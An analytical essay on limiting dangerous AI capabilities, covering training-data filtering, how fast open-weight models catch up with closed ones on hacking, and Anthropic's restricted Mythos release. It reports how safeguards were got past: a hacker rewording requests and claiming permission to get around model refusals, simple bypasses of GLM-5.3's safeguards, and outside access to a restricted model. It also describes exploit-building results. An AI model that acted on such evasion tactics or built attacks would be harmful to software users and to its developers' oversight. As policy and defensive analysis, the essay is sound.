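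Suppose a restriction cuts the success rate of attacks from 48% to 7%, as in Alhindi's experiment, and 10% of users leave for an agent with the original 48% rate. If all users face equally many attacks, the average rate is 11.1%. A stricter design that stops every attack but drives 40% of users to that other agent leaves an average of 19.2%. More attacks succeed overall under the stricter design, even though it is safer for the users who stay.

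As with misusers who switch, the restriction can do more harm than good only if the substitute is worse than the original agent. If attacks on the substitute succeeded 60% of the time, the restriction would do net harm only if more than 77% of users left the restricted agent, where attacks succeed 7% of the time. The danger is greater if the users who leave have the most to lose, such as finance staff who need an agent to read invoices and make payments. OpenAI gives such users less reason to leave by letting an organisation's administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available in Lockdown Mode.

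## Removing knowledge from a model during training

Taking a tool away from an agent does not remove knowledge from the underlying model. A chatbot that cannot browse the web may still answer questions about a dangerous virus because its training data included documents about the virus. A developer can try to prevent this by removing such documents before training begins, which researchers call data filtering.

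Most of a language model's knowledge comes from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. Developers usually deal with dangerous knowledge only after this stage. They may train the model to refuse certain questions, which leaves the knowledge in place, or use unlearning, which adjusts the model's parameters until it answers questions on the dangerous topic badly.

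Unlearning often hides knowledge without destroying it. In the November update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) warn that a small amount of fine-tuning (further training on new examples) can reverse unlearning. This is a serious weakness in open-weight models, which anyone can fine-tune. Fine-tuning should be less effective at giving this knowledge to a model trained on filtered data, because that model never learned the material.

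### How filtering works

The developer chooses a topic and collects examples of documents that do and do not belong to it. A classifier, usually a small model trained on these examples, then scores how likely each training document is to be dangerous. The developer drops the documents that score above a threshold and trains the model on the rest. Finally, the developer compares this model with one trained on unfiltered data, testing both knowledge of the dangerous topic and general ability.

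Dangerous documents are rare, so even an accurate classifier can delete far more harmless documents than dangerous ones. If 10,000 of 100 million documents are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones will miss 500 dangerous documents and delete about a million harmless ones. Lowering the threshold would reduce the misses but delete even more harmless text, probably including a lot of ordinary biology.

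It is also hard to tell in advance which classifier will work. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tried six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The method that was most accurate on AI-written test documents needed too much compute to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second check after a classifier that needed less. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on questions about weapons than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real documents differed too much from the AI-written ones. Filtering with the first classifier alone worked better.

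### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In the most detailed public test, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) examined whether filtering weapons-related biology out of the training data could make open-weight models resistant to tampering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text), the last 50 billion of which came from higher-quality and more specialised material.

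The filter had two stages. The first searched each document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, such as a biography of Albert Camus, passed immediately. About 8% of documents in the main dataset contained two or more. In the second stage, a classifier checked the flagged documents and could clear harmless ones, such as advice to cover your cough. The "strong" version of the filter skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document. The "weak" version used the classifier only on the specialised material, where it removed about 5% of documents instead of 9%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

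To measure what the models knew, O'Brien and colleagues used a multiple-choice exam on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46% on the original exam, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. In a second version, the model judged each answer separately, so it could not compare them. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

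| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers judged separately | General ability (average of four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The strong filter removed 42% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing on the multiple-choice version, and all of it on the other version. General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes mostly from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model.

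The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing when the dangerous topic comes up. Before any tampering, this worked about as well as filtering. Filtering held up better when they fine-tuned the models on scientific papers about that topic. Filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, using about 300 million tokens, whereas earlier protections had usually failed within several hundred steps. Even fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered knowledge.

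O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, because someone able to run 100 could probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be the larger obstacle. The exam they used belongs to a set of exams and datasets that cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. This would deter nearly all opportunistic misusers but not a state.

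Filtering failed when the researchers put a scientific abstract containing the answer in the prompt. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well, since a filtered model can still read and reason. *Deep Ignorance* and a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), both warn that a model with a search tool may find the missing information online. Circuit breaking helped against text supplied in the prompt, but no combination of defences withstood supplied text and fine-tuning together. *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author worries in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that companies are treating filtering as a robust solution, and predicts that even aggressive filtering will stop working as models improve.

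The models were small, had not been trained as assistants, and were tested only on exam questions. The experiment shows that filtering can durably keep facts out of a model, but it did not measure how much less the filtered models would help someone trying to make a weapon.

### Larger models, missing labels and genetic sequences

The effect in Anthropic's experiment was smaller. Chen and colleagues' best filter lowered the model's score on a weapons-related exam from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of its advantage over guessing, without a significant loss on tests of science, code or prose. The unfiltered model had little knowledge of weapons, so the filter had little to remove. The researchers did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the knowledge.

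Two studies from 2026 suggest that filtering works better in larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing individual tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents, with less damage to other abilities. In their largest models, learning medicine to the same level took 7,000 times as much computing after filtering. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters and found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, available in any text, while larger ones gain more from specialist documents. Even 5 billion parameters is small by current standards, so the trend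 may not hold for leading models.

Filtering also depends on finding the dangerous documents. When Roland and colleagues left half of the training data unlabelled, the filtered models predicted text on the subjects meant to be removed as well as an ordinary model does after 85% of its training. The researchers' own method left more of this knowledge out, lowering the figure to 60%. It trains a separate module for each sensitive subject, which the developer can switch off or delete. Once some labelled virology papers have trained the virology module, the model seems to store what it learns from unlabelled ones there too.

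A developer could use such modules to give virology knowledge to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else, or delete the virology module before publishing the weights. This would make it easier to prevent misuse without blocking legitimate research, whereas ordinary filtering takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers as well. Nobody has yet shown that the method works in a commercial model, and Roland and colleagues say it would take significant effort to adopt.

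Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with genetic sequences instead of language. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released the genome model Evo 2 with open weights in 2025. Its developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals and plants, from the training data, and the model performed poorly on those viruses. Later that year, a team led by James Black found that further training on sequences from such viruses restored some of the missing ability. Filtering gives weaker protection when outsiders can easily obtain the excluded data.

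### Why hacking ability is harder to remove

According to Bengio and colleagues, filtering may be better at preventing complex harms, such as help with developing weapons, than simple ones, such as offensive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model that isn't trained on those documents doesn't learn the facts. A model needs no specialist knowledge to be insulting or to try to comply with a harmful request. Some models trained without toxic text were easier to manipulate in certain ways, perhaps because a model has to recognise bad behaviour to avoid it.

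Much of the expertise that hacking requires is also part of ordinary programming. A programmer looking for bugs to fix and an attacker looking for bugs to exploit read the same code and ask similar questions. Filtering out everything that teaches a model to find bugs would probably ruin it as a coding assistant. Unlearning has the same difficulty. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that harmful and benign tasks share vocabulary and reasoning, so trying to suppress one damages the other.

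Roland and colleagues removed research papers on cybersecurity, among other subjects, and measured how well the model could then predict such papers. But most of the ordinary program code stayed in the training data, so the model may have become less familiar with the language of security research without losing much ability to find bugs.

When Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities during training, meaning to lower them while leaving other abilities intact. The Decoder reports that the model scored 64.3% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, up from its predecessor's 53.4%. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber ability similar to its predecessor's. The efforts may therefore have limited hacking ability while coding improved. However,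 Anthropic's announcement does not describe the method or compare the model with a version trained without it, so the effect could have another cause. Anthropic also added safeguards that block high-risk requests.

Anthropic took the milder approach of not deliberately training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, on cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares it with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, a more capable model that is not generally available. In one test, the models searched for unknown flaws in open-source software and tried to exploit them. In another, they tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks.

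| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source targets in which the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with a complete exploit | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox attacks in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |

Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but was much worse at exploiting them. It still produced six times as many working Firefox attacks as Opus 4.8. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's cyber skills mainly to general improvement. The UK AI Security Institute found Opus 5 and Mythos 5 similarly capable in simulated attacks on computer networks. Leaving out specialist training may have slowed the growth of some hacking skills but did not stop it.

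Anthropic ran these tests with its safeguards switched off. In the released product, it blocks requests to write exploits but lets all users search source code for flaws, because programmers need to do this to write secure software. It also blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form in which most software reaches its users, because attackers more often work without the source code. A safeguard can make this distinction based on the request, whereas filtering would have to remove a skill that both tasks use.

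### Filtering and the supply of substitutes

Filtering makes a new open-weight model less useful as a substitute for restricted models, but it does not remove models that people have already downloaded. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 50 out of 100 on some dangerous task, and a new open-weight model would score 70 without filtering and 30 with it. Filtering keeps the best available score at 50 instead of letting it rise to 70, but cannot lower it to 30 because the older model is still available. If a rival releases an unfiltered model six months later that scores 70, the filter has delayed the increase by six months.

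If the new model would have scored only 45 without filtering, sophisticated misusers would have preferred the older one anyway. Filtering could still stop opportunists who would have tried the new model because it was popular and easy to use. Sophisticated misusers might also use the older model for specialist facts and the new one for reasoning, so the score of 30 could understate how much the new model helps them.

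The total effect therefore depends on how many developers filter, and how well. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked the results. Some developers still filter only broad categories. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and leaves filters for individual harms to future models. In 2022, Stability AI removed sexual images from the training data of its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0.

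Filtering may also drive away legitimate users, such as a doctor or virologist who finds that the model lacks knowledge they need. Developers can limit this loss by filtering narrowly, which is easier for a few weapons-related subjects than for medicine or programming. Filtering is most useful for open-weight models, whose developers cannot control who uses them, and most effective when no comparable unfiltered model is already available.

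## How soon a substitute appears

Nobody can observe when each misuser finds a substitute for a withheld capability, so researchers instead measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Most of these measurements concern hacking.

### Matching open models to older closed ones

The most detailed comparison comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Researchers gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model with the closed model whose results were closest, and counted the months between the two release dates.

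AISI used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, such as exploiting a flaw in a website. A technical person who knew little about security could do 18 of them, while 8 required at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind, of which AISI used only a few, was a simulated computer network in which the model had to carry out a whole attack unaided. The one AISI describes most fully, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps across about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

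| Open-weight model | Test | Closest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out 7 months earlier | More than 7 months |

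AISI put the overall lag at four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. CAISI, the US testing centre, also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

The lag was longer for whole attacks than for short tasks, but AISI treats that difference as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model that stalls halfway through an attack may lack the hacking skill, or it may be unable to sustain a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. A determined attacker might do so, which means the true lag could be slightly shorter.

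This method can only count closed models that an open one has already matched. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had observed, and GLM-5.2 was well below them. AISI says its result does not predict whether later open models will make similar jumps.

The open models were also cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though the extra attempts would help only if the model sometimes gets past the step where it usually stalls. On short tasks that both models being compared solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

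### Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In the British and American institutes' joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into attacks. CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark earlier that month, so a difference of a few points on this test means little.

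On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never ran code of the attacker's choice on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The most capable models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times.

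Kimi K3's lag behind the leading models differs across these results. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, and Kimi K3, an open developer's model, did so about three months later. But Kimi K3 had not matched the leading models' reliability, and it had not started to catch up with them at running code of the attacker's choice.

Reliability matters less when failure has few consequences. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. In the simulation, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, because the network has no active defenders and setting off an alert carries no penalty. In a real company, the first failed attempt might alert the security staff.

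### Rival closed models

A substitute can also be another closed model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public 16 days later. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 71% on a set of hacking puzzles, against 66% for Mythos Preview. On ExploitBench, which tests the ability to build attacks, it scored 41% against 57%. The public therefore had an equivalent model for that kind of puzzle but a clearly weaker one for building attacks.

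CAISI tested both models with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public version of GPT-5.5 had them on. That version was therefore a good substitute for legitimate users whose requests it accepted, but for people seeking to misuse it only if they could get past its safeguards. Rivals continued to overtake each other after that. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol outperformed Anthropic's Mythos 5 on The Last Ones.

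### GLM-5.3 and later measurements

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. The company withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that attackers now had access to models like Mythos Preview (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). The team used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Abdullahi describes GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview as close rather than equal (*Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, 2026).

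If GLM-5.3 is an adequate substitute, Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview delayed open access to that level of ability by a little under five months. However, Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and other testers found a larger gap. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the firm's best result for an openly available model.

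The research group Epoch AI combines many hacking tests into one index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these scores:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | August | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April | 162 |
| Mythos Preview | April | 165 |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI, gives a longer lag than AISI's study, but the two organisations appear to count differently. GLM-5.3 falls between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which came out about five and four months before it, so the lag would still be four to five months by AISI's method. The figure of six to seven months fits only if Epoch AI counted back from October, when it published the comparison.

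Both figures are useful. AISI's measures how far behind an open model is on the day it comes out, while Epoch AI's measures how far behind the best available open model is today, so it grows by a day each day until someone releases a better one.

Closed models improved over the same months. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 171 on Epoch AI's index. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. The two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An open model that can substitute for Mythos Preview may therefore still be less capable than the models developers are now deciding whether to withhold.

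### General capability and biology

Lags in general capability are similar. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, on an index that covers many subjects. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. CAISI's tests showed a longer lag, with GLM-5.2 matching the overall ability of GPT-5.2, a model six months older.

None of these studies gives a lag for biology, and AISI warns against applying its hacking results to other subjects. When CAISI asked models sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 answered more of them than the American models did. But the test measured whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were right. It is therefore much less certain how long a developer could keep dangerous biological capabilities scarce.

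### From a download to a successful attack

A lag excludes the delays Commey examined between a model's release and its effective use. The recommended hardware for Kimi K3 is 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, and few small organisations own that many.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used hosted copies of GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox, so they needed no such hardware. They called the work a security exercise, and no provider, including Z.ai, refused or blocked it. The model analyzed fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users, and found ways to exploit the flaws behind them. It built web pages that could steal a file from any visitor using the current version of the browser.

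This worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 of computing for each. Preparation had already brought the researchers' total spending above $100,000, and a novice might not know how to do that work. They also spent around $100,000 on similar attacks against Chrome, and none succeeded. A substitute was therefore available by September for attacking Firefox users, but one may not have been available for attacking Chrome users. A single figure for the lag would average over such differences between targets.

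Harm does not automatically follow once a substitute exists. In early autumn, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that little had visibly changed in the month after its weights were released. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software was then disclosed, which some called "Black October", and more hacks were reported. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox attack, for instance, a criminal must also get people to visit the malicious page.

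Neither his original argument nor the events of October settle the matter. One quiet month is a short time for criminals to adopt a new tool, and many intrusions are discovered much later. A rise in disclosures may also mean that defenders are finding more flaws, which was the purpose of early access.

### Do open models make restriction moot?

Some people conclude that restricting the best hacking models is pointless. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued in June that open models were already extremely useful for many hacking tasks, and that expert researchers were finding flaws with models much less capable than the best ones. He expects that everyone will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos on a desktop computer. He therefore thinks governments should concentrate on improving security, because he considers keeping dangerous models from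 bad actors "an unwinnable battle".

Uren's main example is a hacker in Addis Ababa who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He carelessly edited his own CV on a computer he used for the attacks, and his prompts were often vague, but the models supplied the technical skill he lacked. The two models flagged only ten requests between them in more than 1,000 sessions, and he got past these refusals by rewording the requests and insisting that he had permission. Uren believes the hacker could now do the same with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a personal machine.

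This is a good argument that withholding Mythos cannot stop ordinary hacking, which never needed it, but a weaker argument that withholding it achieves nothing. Uren accepts that the open model Kimi 2.5 was worse than its closed rivals at finding and exploiting flaws, and that attackers could not yet rely on an open model to run a whole campaign. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of these abilities. When Uren wrote, the best open model scored less than half as high as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

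A temporary obstacle can also be useful. In the same column, Uren defends police operations against criminal networks that recover within three to six months, because rebuilding takes up the criminals' time and effort. Delaying access to a new hacking model for about as long could be valuable for similar reasons.

The value of the lag depends mostly on what defenders do with it. AISI calls it a "preparation time", and Fasano and colleagues say that selected defenders used theirs to find more than 10,000 flaws. In Commey's illustrative baseline, defenders take about five months on average to put protection in place. If a substitute reached every attacker after exactly four months, 57% of defenders would be ready, compared with 77% after seven months. Where the lag falls within AISI's range therefore makes a substantial difference, even though the delay is short.

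Slow defenders gain the least. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open releases says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Finding flaws early helps the hospital only once it installs the fixes, and the Firefox experiment shows that a published fix can lead attackers to the flaw. Ament and colleagues therefore recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they are ready to deliver them, and deliver them faster.

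## The restricted release of AI models that can hack

The best-documented defender-first window so far is Claude Mythos Preview's, which began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic supplied most of the available figures on how many flaws the defenders found and how many they fixed.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of testing at Anthropic. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

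The model also found flaws that nobody had reported. One let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and had been there for 27 years. The search that found it took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and turned up several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a working attack by morning. A public release might therefore have helped opportunistic misusers as well as experts.

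Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute its hacking skills to general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently, so Anthropic could not have prevented those skills by skipping a specialist stage of training.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview's ability to build attacks was one of the main reasons for its limited release. They were most concerned that the model could combine several weaknesses into a complete attack. Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available and needed better safeguards before it could offer similar models to everyone.

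Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to fuzzers, programs that feed software random input until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as people had feared, but defenders now rely on them. Carlini and colleagues think attackers could still gain more at first if developers release models carelessly. They wanted defenders to start securing the most important systems before similar models became widely available.

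Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and calls the project "a fantastic PR move". He may be partly right about finding flaws, since the public Opus 5 later found them almost as often as the restricted Mythos 5. But Mythos Preview clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 in CAISI's test of building attacks, the ability that most concerned Anthropic.

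### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its defensive programme Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it began with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

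A small group can protect many people if its software is widely used. When Anthropic added about 150 organisations on 2 June, it estimated that, for most of its partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The new members came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and health care. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. The programme then had about 200 members, but Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) also says that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

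The window did not close on a single day, because different people got different substitutes at different times:

| Date in 2026 | Weeks after 7 April | Who gained access to what |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April | 2 | The public, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with safeguards |
| 2 June | 8 | About 150 more organisations, to Mythos Preview |
| 9 June | 9 | The public, to a Mythos-class model with safeguards |
| 21 August | 19 | Business customers, to code scans by Mythos 5 |
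| Late August | 20 | Anyone with enough computing power, to the open-weight GLM-5.3 |
| 6 October | 26 | Vetted organisations and individuals, by application, to Mythos 5.1 |

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, but GLM-5.3 arrived in under three months. By then, businesses had been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 for about a week, and independent researchers still could not apply for direct access to a Mythos model.

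### Unauthorised access

At least one group of outsiders used the restricted model itself rather than waiting for a substitute. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since, though reportedly not for hacking. Fortune (2026) wrote on 23 April that the group still had access. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised use through an outside vendor's systems.

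Commey's formula for a defender's head start leaves out leaks from the selected recipients, which become more likely as the number of recipients grows. If each organisation had an independent 1% chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be 39% with 50 organisations and 87% with 200. Widening access quickly helps more defenders but also gives intruders more organisations to target.

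A leak of this kind does less lasting damage than theft of the model's weights. Mythos Preview ran on hosted systems, so Anthropic could cut off intruders once it identified them. Fortune's report suggests that identifying this group took more than two weeks.

### The difference between Fable and Mythos

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. Anthropic describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, classifiers check for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier detects one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 lacks the restrictions on hacking.

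Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the newest versions, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, also share the same underlying model. It attributes the differences in their test scores to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene.

Anthropic therefore now withholds only some of the model's abilities from the public, not the model itself. Someone who wants to misuse those abilities could get them by tricking Fable's classifiers, without stealing Mythos or finding a substitute. Anthropic reports that outsiders searched for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on many kinds of request. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one during a brief test. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

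These safeguards also block harmless work. Anthropic said at launch that they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A security team would trigger them much more often than that, because its ordinary work involves the subjects the classifiers check for.

### How defenders qualify

Anthropic introduced a way for more security professionals to apply in October. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access, all of which include Mythos models:

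| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to intrusions, analysing malware, checking flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, building attacks | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

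Individuals must show a government-issued identity document and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations that want Red Team Access must run background checks on staff and provide evidence of their security work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for Specialized Access. Anthropic also considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

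OpenAI had started a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes automated identity checks for individuals and a special model for the programme's highest levels. The Decoder reports that OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in three forms: the ordinary public model, a version with looser filters for defensive work, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had the fewest restrictions, for authorised break-in tests. Most defenders could therefore use the same model as attackers, but with fewer safeguards.

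OpenAI released its latest restricted model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of approved customers on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the model built working attacks for 948 Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, which Mozilla rated highly severe and began fixing soon after receiving the reports.

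Both companies want to see what approved users do. OpenAI may limit its most permissive models for customers who don't let it keep records of their requests. Anthropic normally keeps 30 days of records for Mythos models. But a defender investigating a break-in may not want to send stolen passwords or customer data to an outside company, even a trusted one.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

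By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic's first update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that several partners were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

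Fixing open-source software, which is often the work of volunteers, went much more slowly. Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and it publishes running totals for the flaws its models find. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the totals for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
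|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Flaws known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month and maintainers patched about 100. These rates are approximate because the May total may have been inflated by duplicate reports that Anthropic stopped counting in November, and because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. The totals cover all of Anthropic's models, not just Mythos.

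A model can produce a suspected flaw in minutes, but people have to do most of the work after that. Usually, an outside security firm reproduces the problem and judges its severity, then someone writes a report for the project's maintainers. The maintainers have to understand the flaw, write a patch that doesn't break anything else and release it. By November, Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws, and the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

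Anthropic sends other findings to maintainers without this check, which saves its reviewers time but can leave maintainers with false alarms. Several maintainers said they were short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Many were already dealing with large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people.

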